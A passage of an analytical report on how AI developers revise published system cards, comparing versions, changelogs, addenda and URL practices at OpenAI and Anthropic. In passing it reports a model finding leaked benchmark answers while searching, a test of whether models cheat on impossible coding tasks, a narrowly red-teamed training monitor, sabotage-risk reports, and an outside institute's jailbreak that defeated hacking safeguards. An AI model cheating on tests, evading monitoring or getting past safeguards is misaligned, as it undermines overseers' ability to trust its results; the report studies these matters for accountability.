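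Different hashes are a reason to compare the text of two copies, but they don't prove that the developer edited it. Exporting the same document to PDF a second time may record a new creation time inside the file, which changes the hash without changing anything a reader would see.

Searching both GPT-4.5 files for "not a frontier model" would answer the main question in seconds. But a search finds only changes the reader already suspects. To find the rest, the reader has to extract the text of both files and compare them with a program that marks every difference.

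PDF formatting makes versions harder to compare. The deleted passage runs from page 7 onto page 8, and the word "computational" is split across two lines. The Readwise copy still has it as "compu- tational", so a search for the normal spelling would miss it. Removing a line can also shift the text after it, so a page-by-page comparison may report changes on pages where the wording is the same. Rejoining the broken lines and comparing whole paragraphs works better. Charts need a separate check by eye, because a text comparison may miss a number that appears only in an image.

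Anyone can alter a PDF or change the date their own computer shows for it, so a reader who accuses a developer of an unmarked edit should get the dates of both versions from someone with no stake in the accusation. If a line is in one Internet Archive capture of the file and missing from the next, the developer removed it between the two captures. But captures can be far apart, and the Archive may have saved the landing page without the PDF. A reader who expects a card to change can ask the Archive to save the PDF itself.

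News reports date the change to the GPT-4.5 system card almost as precisely as an archive could. OpenAI must have replaced the file after releasing the card and before 2:40 pm Pacific, when TechCrunch reported the change. Kahn's article independently confirmed it later that day.

A published hash can also show that a file existed by a certain date. If someone posts the hash of a card on the day of release and produces the file a year later, anyone can check whether the two match. If they do, the file existed when the hash was posted. Repositories such as Hugging Face make this easier by keeping a history of uploads alongside the hashes.

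OpenAI's file server still holds a copy of the first version, with February 27 on the cover and the deleted line in place. This is the best evidence in this case because it doesn't depend on a third party's copy.

Web pages are harder to compare than PDFs because the content around a card can change even when the card does not. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated monitoring service, detected a revision to the web page of OpenAI's GPT-5 card on September 9, 2026, and rated it low severity. A heading had disappeared from the opening line, and OpenAI had replaced three recommended articles with newer ones. A hash of the whole page would change whether OpenAI replaced those links or rewrote a risk rating, so the comparison should cover only the card's own text.

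### How web addresses decide which versions survive

The first GPT-4.5 card remained on OpenAI's server because the company evidently put the new file at a different address and linked to that one from the launch post. Routine decisions like this about where to store a file often determine whether an old version stays available.

When a developer overwrites a system card at the same address, every reader gets the latest text, including people who follow an old link. Most of them need the latest text if the revision corrects a dangerous mistake or an outdated account of a safeguard. But readers can then find the old text only if an outsider saved it, and a researcher who quoted the card may find that their citation leads to a page without the quotation.

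OpenAI's newer web cards are vulnerable to unmarked edits. The *GPT-5 System Card*, for example, has a single web address, and its publication date appears only on the page. That date can show readers that the card has changed only if OpenAI updates it with each edit, which it did not do when it revised the o1 page.

Some developers put a date in the file name. CodingMall's *How does GPT-4.5's performance compare to GPT-4o in terms of hallucinations* cites two addresses for the GPT-4.5 card. One file name has no date, and the other ends in "2272025", for February 27, 2025. The dated file may be the revised version, but the date can't confirm this because OpenAI published both versions that day. A date on the cover wouldn't distinguish them either, so readers would need a version number or a time of day.

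Dates in file names work better when revisions are weeks apart, provided that the developer changes the name each time. If the developer overwrites the file but keeps the old name, readers will reasonably assume that the text is older than it is.

Other developers give each version a new address. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, is stored at three addresses. This protects old versions best, since publishing a new one does not erase the last. But someone who follows an old link gets the old text with no warning that a newer version exists, a problem that overwriting avoids.

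A card's web address may not show which version is newer. Many addresses contain a long random code, including that of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). This causes little trouble for an addendum, which has its own title and date and isn't meant to replace anything. But when a card has two versions, a reader who has the address of one can't work out the address of the other. An old version can therefore still be online, but readers who didn't save its address may be unable to find it.

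Developers could avoid most of these problems by using two kinds of web address, as preprint servers (where scientists post papers before formal publication) already do. A general address always leads to the latest version of a paper, and each version also has a permanent, numbered address. If OpenAI had done this with GPT-4.5, readers of the launch post would still have received the new file, and anyone who wondered about the missing line could have checked version 1.

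## Changelogs inside the document and what their entries show

Anthropic makes its revisions much easier to find than OpenAI does. When it edits a system card, it adds a dated changelog on page 2, between the cover and the summary. Most entries give a section number, and the better ones give the old wording next to the new.

A system card keeps its original cover date after revisions, so the changelog is often the only sign of how recent a copy is. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, still had June 9, 2026 on its cover in late July, after two rounds of edits.

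### How the practice developed

Anthropic published the Claude 4 system card in May 2025 without a changelog, then added one on July 16 with two entries. One recorded small formatting fixes, such as changing a semicolon to a comma. The other read "Added footnote 28", without describing the footnote's content.

On September 2, Anthropic used the same changelog to record a more important correction. The main document had given wrong figures for Claude Code Impossible Tasks, which tests whether a model cheats when a programming task has no honest solution. Anthropic had published the correct figures on August 5 in its addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, but the wrong ones stayed in the main document for another four weeks.

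Anthropic now makes its first edits much sooner after release. It changed the card for Claude Opus 4.6 one day after releasing the model in February 2026. It did the same in April with the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. The first edits to the Fable 5 card came after two days, and those to the Claude Opus 4.8 card after six. The Opus 4.6 changelog has entries on four dates between February 6 and March 6, while the one for Opus 4.8 is a single line.

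New cards still come out without a changelog, as Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 did on September 1. So if a copy has no changelog, Anthropic may never have changed the card, or the copy may predate the changes.

### What kinds of changes the entries record

The table sorts the main entries from six changelogs. Five of the changelogs are in system cards, and the sixth is in the alignment risk report that accompanied the Mythos Preview card.

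| Kind of change | Examples | Do the entries give the old and new text? |
|---|---|---|
| Typography | Claude 4: a semicolon. Opus 4.6: capital letters in footnotes. Fable 5: American spelling. Mythos Preview risk report: page numbers | Sometimes |
| Attribution | Mythos Preview: a quotation from another model, and an outside evaluator's findings. Fable 5: a missing credit to the Center for AI Safety, and the wrong model name on three sets of figures | Only for the figures |
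| Numbers | Claude 4: Impossible Tasks. Opus 4.6: scores on three tests | For Opus 4.6 but not for Claude 4 |
| Method | Opus 4.6: the name of a computer-use test. Opus 4.8: a limit on text. Fable 5: an effort setting and a grading rule. Mythos Preview risk report: the scope of a red-teaming exercise | Mostly |
| Commitments | Opus 4.6: which future models will get a sabotage report | Yes |
| Risk conclusions | Fable 5: the level of alignment risk. Mythos Preview risk report: whether Anthropic can keep risks low | For Fable 5 only |

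Typographical entries are common and make substantive changes harder to find. In the June 11 changelog for Fable 5, the entry for a rewritten safeguard description appears among notes on spelling and formatting. Some entries that look trivial are also substantive. The only one for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card changes "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in a section on teams of agents. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the limit determines how long a model can work on a problem. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens meaningfully improved results on a web-search test. Anyone trying to reproduce the Opus 4.8 result with the limit in the original card could have got a lower score and wrongly attributed it to the model.

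Anthropic originally labelled Fable 5 results "Mythos" in figures in three sections of the system card. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and hacking. The wrong label therefore presented results for the public product as results for the model that a few vetted partners use.

Even an entry with exact numbers can mislead. On February 10, Anthropic recorded that it had corrected the Opus 4.6 card's score on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions with images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. The corrected score was that of the older Claude Opus 4.5, included for comparison, but most readers of the entry would take it to be Opus 4.6's own. The original card's summary table already had the correct figure, and Opus 4.6's score was 73.9% in both versions.

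One entry gives the wrong section number. On June 25, Anthropic wrote that it had corrected its description of BenchCAD, another visual test, in Section 8.15.4 of the Fable 5 card. The earlier description included a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the test. But Section 8.15.4 covers the method for multi-agent tests, and BenchCAD is in Section 8.16.4, five pages later.

### A quotation from the wrong model

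The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation from Section 7.9 because the words had come from Claude Opus 4.6. The section is in a chapter called "Impressions", in which employees shared outputs they found striking or amusing. The safety argument didn't depend on the quotation, but the quotation didn't serve the chapter's purpose of conveying the new model's character.

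Anthropic named the section and the true source in the entry but did not repeat the quotation. Someone who has already quoted a passage from Section 7.9 knows enough to check whether that passage is still there, but someone who only has the new version can't find out what the quotation was.

The last item in the same changelog is vaguer but may matter more, because outside assessments are some of the only evidence in a card that doesn't come from the developer. Eleos AI Research, an outside organization that studies the welfare of AI systems, had assessed Mythos Preview. Anthropic corrected its account of the findings in two sections "to reflect the most recent version of their report". It had apparently summarized an earlier draft, so readers briefly had an outdated account. The entry doesn't include the old or new findings, so a reader can't tell whether the correction made the model's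 welfare look better or worse.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also renamed its internal version of an index of overall capability because it shared a name with a public leaderboard. Readers might have compared scores from the two as if they were on the same scale. The contents page of the Opus 4.8 card uses the new name, AECI.

### How much of the monitoring Anthropic had tested

Anthropic published a separate risk report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), with the Mythos Preview card. In it, the company assesses whether the model might take harmful actions on its own, such as corrupting safety research or hiding weaknesses in code. Anthropic concludes in both the April 7 version and the April 10 revision that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

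Part of the argument concerns reinforcement learning, a part of Anthropic's training in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic first checks the tasks for flaws that might reward bad behaviour, then monitors the model's attempts for problems the check missed. It acknowledged that it had not measured how well the check worked and that some flawed tasks had got through. The monitoring therefore had to make up for some of these failures, and Anthropic had tested it by red-teaming to find out how much known bad behaviour it would catch.

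According to the April 10 changelog, that exercise covered only "one key component" of the monitoring system. Anthropic also clarified which datasets it had used.

The difference matters because a result for one component is weak evidence of how the whole system performs. If several components look for problems independently, the system might catch more than the tested one does alone. If each component examines only what the previous one passed on, the system can't catch more than its weakest component. Readers of the first version had no reason to ask which arrangement applied.

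Anthropic states plainly in the entry that the test was narrower than the original text implied, which is enough to warn readers of the problem. It doesn't name the component or say whether it reconsidered its conclusion about the monitoring after narrowing the claim. It left the overall rating at very low.

Another entry in this changelog describes its change less adequately. Anthropic wrote that it had updated the introduction and Section 10.2 to clarify that they concern failures like those already found in Mythos Preview, "not all future alignment risks". In the original introduction, Anthropic wrote that it would need to speed up its work to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". In the revised introduction, it wrote that there was "an achievable path to significant improvement" for at least the failures it had identified.

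The entry records that Anthropic narrowed the range of risks, but not that it also replaced a path to keeping risks low with a path to improvement. That is a weaker claim, because risks can improve significantly and still be too high. Anthropic may have thought that the second change followed from the first, since nobody can promise to keep overall risk low by fixing only some kinds of failure. Even so, a reader who relied on the changelog would miss that the company had withdrawn a reassurance about its future models.

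### One word in a commitment

Anthropic changed how the Opus 4.6 card describes an earlier promise to produce sabotage risk reports, which examine whether a model might secretly undermine the company's work. In the February 5 version, Anthropic wrote that it had committed, in the Opus 4.5 card, to producing such a report for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. On February 10, it changed the quoted phrase to "all future frontier models".

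This changelog entry is close to ideal. Anthropic quoted both wordings, gave the section number and explained that it wanted to match the language of the original commitment. If the Opus 4.5 card did contain the word "frontier", the commitment had always been the narrower one, and the mistake was in the February 5 version. Anyone can check this in the Opus 4.5 card, preferably in an early copy, because Anthropic has revised that card too, including a passage on its practice of not training on the model's reasoning.

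The entry omits the consequence, which became clear within a week. On February 17, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. In its card, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.6 was "not a frontier model", meaning that it did not broadly advance the industry's state of the art. The company included a short analysis in the card instead of preparing a full sabotage report, arguing that Sonnet 4.6 was no more capable than Opus 4.6 in any way relevant to sabotage.

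Under the February 5 wording, Anthropic would have had to say whether Sonnet 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4.5, which was not obvious. Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.5 on two coding tests (79.6% against 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and 59.1% against 59.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0), but it beat the newer and generally stronger Opus 4.6 on some measures. Anthropic no longer had to decide once the commitment applied only to frontier models.

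The short analysis was probably adequate, because Anthropic had just published a full report on the stronger Opus 4.6. The timing is not evidence of bad faith either, if the new wording really was the original wording. But the narrower wording raises the same concern as OpenAI's description of GPT-4.5, because Anthropic decides which of its models count as frontier.

Anthropic marked another change to the same passage in the text itself. It had originally promised that the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 would appear shortly after launch. When the report came out, Anthropic left that sentence unchanged and added a dated note in brackets with a link to the report. The word "frontier", a few lines earlier, has no such note, so only people who read the changelog would know it was new.

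### From "low" to "very low"

The most prominent error was in the summary of the Fable 5 card. As late as June 13, Anthropic wrote there that its overall assessment on alignment "remains that risk is low". On June 25, 16 days after the release, it changed "low" to "very low" and explained in the changelog that the summary should match the full assessment in Section 2.4.

"Low" and "very low" are different ratings. In the Mythos Preview card, for example, Anthropic rated the risk from novel biological weapons "low" and the risk from misaligned models "very low". Anyone comparing Anthropic's ratings across releases would have concluded from the Fable 5 summary that alignment risk had gone up a level.

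When a summary and a chapter disagree, either could be wrong, and a company has an obvious interest in choosing the more favourable version. Some independent evidence suggests that Anthropic chose correctly here. The summary's "remains" implies that the rating had not changed, and the rating in the April risk report was "very low". The June 11 changelog also lists two small edits to Section 2.4, neither about the rating.

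The entry gives the old words, the new words, the location and the reason, so a reader needs nothing else to understand it. The delay is harder to excuse, because the summary is only two pages long and is the part of a card of more than 300 pages that people are most likely to read. Anthropic had already gone through the document on June 11 to standardize its spelling, but the wrong risk rating was still on the first page of the summary.

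### The BrowseComp correction of March 2026

Anthropic gave its most detailed account of a correction when it lowered four scores on BrowseComp, an OpenAI test. Its 1,266 questions measure how well a model can find obscure facts on the web.

Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp in two ways. In the single-agent setting, one copy of the model searched the web, read pages and ran code, using up to 10 million tokens and summarizing its earlier work whenever it ran short of space. In the multi-agent setting, a coordinating copy had no search tools and could only assign parts of the problem to other copies, which did the research.

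A test like this is hard to keep secure because the model needs web access. Once someone posts a question and its answer online, the model can come across the answer while searching. This differs from the more familiar problem of test answers in training data, because the model can look up an answer it was never trained on.

In the changelog, Anthropic mentioned "leaks" and "unintended solutions" but did not say where the answers had appeared. It linked to a blog post whose address includes "eval-awareness", a common term for a model recognizing that someone is testing it. In the card, Anthropic described more fully how it handled the same problem on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. It blocked a list of websites during the test, then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read every transcript and flag any in which Opus 4.6 seemed to have found an answer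 on a page discussing the exam. Employees reviewed the flagged transcripts and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases.

These checks miss some cases. On February 17, Anthropic reported that an improved version of the checks had found three more cases on Humanity's Last Exam, and it lowered Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. It published the Sonnet 4.6 card the same day and had to lower that card's BrowseComp scores 17 days later.

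When the improved check flagged a BrowseComp answer in the single-agent setting, Anthropic marked it wrong and did not rerun the question. In the multi-agent setting, it blocked the pages that had leaked the answers, reran the flagged questions and counted the ones that the model still answered correctly.

The entries contain enough detail to check the arithmetic. Each question is worth about 0.079 percentage points, so dividing the drop in a score by that figure gives the number of correct answers the model lost.

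| Model and setting | Old score | New score | Answers lost, from the scores | Answers lost, from the text of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 83.97% (1,063 correct) | 83.73% (1,060) | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 86.81% (1,099) | 86.57% (1,096) | 3 | 3 (11 flagged, 8 still correct) |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 74.72% (946) | 74.01% (937) | 9 | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 82.62% (1,046) | 82.07% (1,039) | 7 | 6 (11 flagged, 5 still correct) |

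All eight scores correspond to a whole number of questions. This would be very unlikely if they were averages over several runs, so each probably comes from a single run.

Three of the four score drops match the entry's text, but the drop in Sonnet 4.6's multi-agent score does not. Anthropic wrote that 5 of the 11 flagged questions "remained correct", so the model should have lost 6 answers and scored 82.15%. The published score of 82.07% implies that it lost 7. Perhaps only 4 remained correct, Anthropic changed the grade of another question without mentioning it, or it miscalculated the score, but the entry doesn't give enough information to tell. The difference is only one question out of 1,266, but it means that either the correction or its description contains a mistake.

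The single-agent method was also stricter than the multi-agent one. In the multi-agent runs, the two models answered 13 of the 22 flagged questions correctly once Anthropic blocked the leaks. If the same proportion held for the single-agent runs, the models could have answered about 7 of their 12 flagged questions correctly without the leaks. The corrected single-agent scores may therefore be slightly too low.

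Anthropic also rechecked only the best single-agent result for each model. The Opus 4.6 card charts accuracy at several token limits for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, and the other points on the chart still rely on the weaker check. Errors of this size would barely affect Anthropic's main claim from the chart, that Opus 4.6 is 20 percentage points more accurate than Opus 4.5 for the same number of tokens.

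None of the corrections changes how good the models look, because the largest was 0.71 percentage points and chance alone produces an uncertainty of about one point with 1,266 questions and scores in this range. The entries are more useful for showing how often the original check failed. In each multi-agent run, the improved check flagged 11 answers, nearly 1% of the test, and the entries imply that Anthropic had originally counted them as correct. The company did not say how many leaked answers the original check had caught, so the total is unknown.

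Later cards give outsiders more information for checking results. The contents page of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card lists an appendix of websites blocked during BrowseComp. The Opus 4.6 card has no such appendix, and the Fable 5 card, published less than two weeks after the Opus 4.8 card, doesn't list one. In July, Anthropic added instructions to the Claude Sonnet 5 card for reproducing the BrowseComp result through its public API, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026). Outsiders could use those instructions to check the score itself as well as the arithmetic.

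### What a changelog can't show

Changelogs don't include errors that nobody has found, some of which are easy to spot. In mid-March, after Anthropic had corrected the Sonnet 4.6 card, the paragraph on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons still ended with the judgement that "Sonnet Opus 4.6", a model that doesn't exist, did not cross the danger threshold. The context makes it clear that Anthropic meant Sonnet 4.6, but the error is in the sentence that states the company's conclusion about these weapons.

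The Opus 4.6 card still had similar mistakes after four rounds of corrections. Anthropic introduced a table of Opus 4.6's web-browsing results as if it covered only Opus 4.5. In the table of contents, the section numbers for the biological tests skip from 8.2.4.2 to 8.2.4.4, so either the numbering is wrong or a section is missing from the list.

Outsiders can find mistakes like these by reading carefully, but they can't find a wrong score that looks plausible. Only Anthropic had the transcripts that revealed the BrowseComp leaks. The Opus 4.6 card also describes how such errors might arise. Anthropic's staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the evaluation software and analyse results "under time pressure", and the company warned that teams in this position may accept code they don't fully understand. It did not think this had caused a significant problem with Opus 4.6. The length of a changelog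 may therefore reflect how thoroughly a developer checks its work and whether it is still looking for errors.

Changes the developer didn't list are easier to check for, because anyone with both versions can compare them. In the Opus 4.6 card, every substantive change in wording or numbers between the original of February 5 and the early March version appears in the changelog, at least from the introduction to the end of the BrowseComp results. Those pages make up only about a fifth of the document and don't include the chapters on safeguards, alignment and dangerous capabilities.

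This result is better than Zhu's study of safety frameworks would suggest. Zhu found that developers often left material changes out of their summaries. But the edit to the introduction of the Mythos Preview risk report is closer to that pattern, because Anthropic listed it but described only part of it. Someone checking a changelog should therefore compare the old and new versions of the passages it mentions as well as the ones it doesn't.

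Automated comparison can also exaggerate the number of changes. For the Sonnet 5 card, ConductAtlas counted 251 modified sentences between its copies of July 8 and July 14, but the only changelog entry it reported was the one about BrowseComp. It described the rest as adjustments to spacing, punctuation and page numbers, with no apparent change to the safety findings. Many of them may not be edits. In the March file for Opus 4.6, almost every line of text starts and ends with invisible characters, most of which are missing from the February file. A program that didn't ignore them would mark nearly the whole card as changed.

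The same kind of program would have missed one of the real corrections, the change in Opus 4.6's single-agent BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The exact score appears only in two charts, so correcting it didn't change the text of that section. Readers know about the correction because Anthropic listed it in the changelog.

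## When the model or its safeguards change after the card is published

Most entries in Anthropic's changelogs fix statements that were wrong from the start. If a statement was accurate when published but the product has since changed, a developer can rewrite the text, add a dated note, publish an addendum, or leave the card alone and announce the change elsewhere.

Each option has drawbacks, because some people read the card as a record of the release and others read it as a description of the current product.

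| Choice | What it preserves | What it loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the text | An accurate description of the current product | The description of the product at release, unless the developer quotes it | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Add a dated note | A single document, with a sign that it has changed | The boundary between old and new text, unless the developer marks it | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
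| Publish an addendum | The original text, often with a comparison of old and new versions | A single place to look | GPT-5, October 27, 2025 |
| Leave the card alone | The original text, which later cards may refer to | Any sign in the card that the product has changed | GPT-5, October 3 to 26, 2025 |

### The Fable 5 safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that look for risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request in the Claude app, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic also disclosed in the system card that it had added a different kind of safeguard, aimed at people using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models.

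The software developer Simon Willison quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic wrote that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The possible methods Anthropic listed were changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push a model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (extra training that adjusts only a small part of a model). It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

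AI researchers began protesting within hours, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Some objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. Others objected more to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters for hacking and biology but called the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

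The secrecy also made the model harder to evaluate. If Fable 5 gave a poor answer about training a large model, customers and outside testers couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had weakened the answer.

Anthropic backed down on June 10. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, starting that week. Developers using the model's API would receive a reason for each refusal.

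Anthropic gave a fuller explanation on X, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which had allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It also told Goldman that users might now see more false positives.

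### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

By June 11, Anthropic had rewritten the card. In the changelog, Anthropic explains that it changed both the safeguard and the references to it throughout the document, then lists four edits:

- It updated the main description in Section 1.5, which now covers a safeguard that triggers a fallback to an Opus model.
- It removed a footnote in Section 2.4.3.1 about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard, calling it no longer relevant.
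- It removed the word "further" from the same section, because the safeguard was no longer different in nature from Fable 5's others.
- It kept the discussion of model welfare in Section 7.6, but made clear that the concerns there were about the earlier version.

The new version still includes a fair amount about how the first safeguard affected the model. In Section 7.6, Anthropic explains that the safeguard modified the model's capabilities while the model was running. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5, the version of the model without the extra safeguards. The launched version did not increase apparent distress. In interviews, Mythos 5 had also raised concerns about the safeguards, and Anthropic reports having resolved the central ones by launch.

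The effect on users is harder to reconstruct. None of the passages in Anthropic's list mentions that the safeguard was hidden, which many people had protested. Readers can learn this from the statement on X, which the changelog links to. The new description also omits the three methods and the traffic estimate, which can still be found in saved copies and in quotations like Willison's.

Anthropic did not replace the earlier estimates with a new one, which would have been useful because it expected more false positives. It had originally written that the safeguard "will not affect the vast majority of coding work". It now writes that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". "Should" is more cautious than "will", but the new claim covers people who are much more likely to trigger the classifiers.

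Rewriting the text also made part of the card anachronistic. Section 2.4.3.1 refers to safeguards in place "as of the release of Fable 5" and directs readers to Section 1.5, which now describes the visible fallback that Anthropic introduced after the release. The cover is still dated June 9, so anyone who skips the changelog will conclude that Fable 5 always told users when it redirected these requests. The new text may even have appeared slightly before the change was complete, because Anthropic had said that part of the API support would take a few more days.

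The changelog lists no new tests of Fable 5 with the visible fallback. Anthropic measured the model's capabilities with its production safeguards on, so sending more requests to a weaker model could lower some scores. One of the benchmarks, FrontierSWE, includes designing new training optimizers, which is close to the work the classifiers are meant to detect. The difference is probably small, but Anthropic's description of the test doesn't specify which version of the safeguard was active, if either was.

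Anthropic was right to rewrite the description. If it had left the card alone, later customers would have read that Anthropic secretly weakened some answers when it no longer did. It also acknowledged the earlier safeguard in the changelog. But it could have added a few sentences to Section 1.5 explaining that the safeguard was hidden at first, how it worked and how much traffic Anthropic had expected it to affect. It had already preserved the welfare findings in this way.

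The new description was soon out of date for another reason. On June 12, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until July 1, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### The GPT-5.5 note

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* on April 23, 2026, and updated it the next day. In a one-sentence note at the end of the introduction, OpenAI gives the date of the update and states that it added more information about safeguards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in the API. The note is easier to find than the footnote OpenAI used for o1, but OpenAI did not identify the passages it had added.

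The most likely addition is in Section 9.3.2.4, on action against accounts that misuse the model for hacking. OpenAI explains that a business using the API can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can act against one abusive person without cutting off everyone else who uses the same application. OpenAI also describes arrangements with customers that do a lot of security work or serve programmers. For some, it preserves content that its classifiers flag as a severe hacking risk, so that its staff can investigate. Others share information about threats with OpenAI instead.

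A business customer would want to know whether OpenAI had just added the passage about keeping flagged content. But the card also mentions the API elsewhere, such as in a passage on how developers can customize when the model asks for confirmation before a risky action. Without a copy from April 23, readers can only guess which text is new.

Another passage looks like the result of an edit. OpenAI repeats itself in two consecutive sentences about SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the model's knowledge of biology. In one, SecureBio had access without "API-level content filtering", and in the other, without "system level biological risk content filters". OpenAI may have meant to replace one with the other, but the card doesn't show whether it edited the passage on April 24.

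The note is also unclear about what prompted the update. OpenAI may have introduced the API safeguards overnight, in which case the original card was accurate when published, or it may already have had them on April 23 and left them out, in which case the card was incomplete.

Two other passages in the card describe testing that could have led to further updates. SecureBio had tested checkpoints that differed slightly from the released model and planned to repeat the tests on the released one. The UK AI Security Institute had spent six hours developing a jailbreak that defeated the hacking safeguards on every malicious query OpenAI provided. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying that the final version worked. The card has no later results for either, and the only update it lists is from April 24.

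### Addenda to the GPT-5 and Claude 4 cards

An addendum works well when the developer has new test results to report. OpenAI expected to need more tests when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It reported in the card that gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most questions in ChatGPT, did significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, and it promised improvements in both areas. It gave no results for emotional dependency or mental distress, but wrote that it was working on reliable benchmarks and expected to share more soon.

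On October 3, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognize signs of distress and guide people toward real-world support. It had developed the update with more than 170 mental health experts. On October 27, it published the safety results in "Sensitive conversations", an addendum comparing the October 3 model with the August 15 version on emotional reliance, mental health and resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI reported that the update produced 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour.

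This is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how often the new model still fails. A 70% reduction would leave 3% of responses inadequate if 10% had been inadequate before, or 0.3% if 1% had been.

Readers also can't assume that the addendum's comparison starts with the version of the model described in the original card. OpenAI published the card on August 7, but the addendum compares the versions of August 15 and October 3.

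OpenAI mentioned the October 3 update in its release notes, but the public had to wait 24 days for its safety results. The update was an improvement by OpenAI's measures, so the delay may have done no harm. But if the update had made the model worse, users would have waited just as long to find out.

The page introducing the addendum links back to the August card. The card's passage on emotional distress still contains OpenAI's promise to share more soon, with no note that it has since done so. The card's introduction has no update notice either.

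Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and an addendum to the Claude 4 card together, so there was no delay. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) covers a new model, whereas OpenAI's October addendum covers a change to an existing product. Anthropic's addendum refers readers to the May card for methods and reports fewer tests, with results for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 side by side. Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. It refused 0.08% of harmless requests, up from 0.05%. Cooperation with egregious misuse fell by about 25%, but Opus 4.1 did slightly worse on some tests of cheating at programming tasks.

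Anthropic had changed some of the tests since May, adding policy areas, replacing a few prompts and testing only in English. Side-by-side results were therefore important, because a reader who compared Opus 4.1's score in the addendum with Opus 4's in the May card could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

Anthropic also explained that it could do less testing because its policy required comprehensive evaluations only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo them. A model qualified if it had at least four times the effective compute, which accounts for both the amount of computation and how efficiently the developer uses it, or if it had accumulated six months' worth of further training and other improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic described its dangerous-capability tests as voluntary.

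Readers who rely on an older document also inherit its errors, such as the wrong Impossible Tasks figures in the May card.

A document's title doesn't always show what kind of revision it is. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published on December 11, 2025, the day GPT-5.2 launched, covers a new family of models and doesn't revise the August GPT-5 card. OpenAI describes the safety measures as "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 card and the GPT-5.1 addendum, which it had published a month earlier. A reader who wants a full account of GPT-5.2's safeguards may therefore need all three documents.

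Anthropic now publishes full cards even for models whose version numbers suggest a small change. Its addendum for Opus 4.1 was just over 20 pages, while its separate card for Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, is about ten times as long. Full cards spare readers from combining documents, but they contain a great deal of repetition.

### Leaving the card alone

A developer can also leave the card unchanged and announce the new version elsewhere, as OpenAI first did with the o1 update of December 17, 2024. News posts and help pages reach more users than system cards, but they rarely serve the same purpose.

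On August 7, 2026, for example, Anthropic announced in a news post that it had changed Fable 5's biology classifiers to stop them from blocking harmless questions, such as requests for help with lab results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

This change affects a safety argument in the June card. Anthropic concluded in that card that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons, and it relied on the classifiers to keep this ability out of Fable 5. The argument still holds if the new classifiers let through only harmless questions. To check this, a reader would need to know how many dangerous requests the new classifiers still catch, and the June version of the card can't include that figure because it predates them.

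Anthropic also has a help page on the current fallbacks for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, where it says it has kept revising the safeguards since the first launch. The page is the best place for users to find out why a different model answered, but it is less useful for studying the original release because it describes the product as it is now.

New test results for an older model sometimes appear only in a newer model's card. The comparison figures in the GPT-5.5 card, for example, come from the latest versions of earlier models. OpenAI adds that the tests vary somewhat, so a reader can't tell whether a score changed because OpenAI updated the model or because of that variation.

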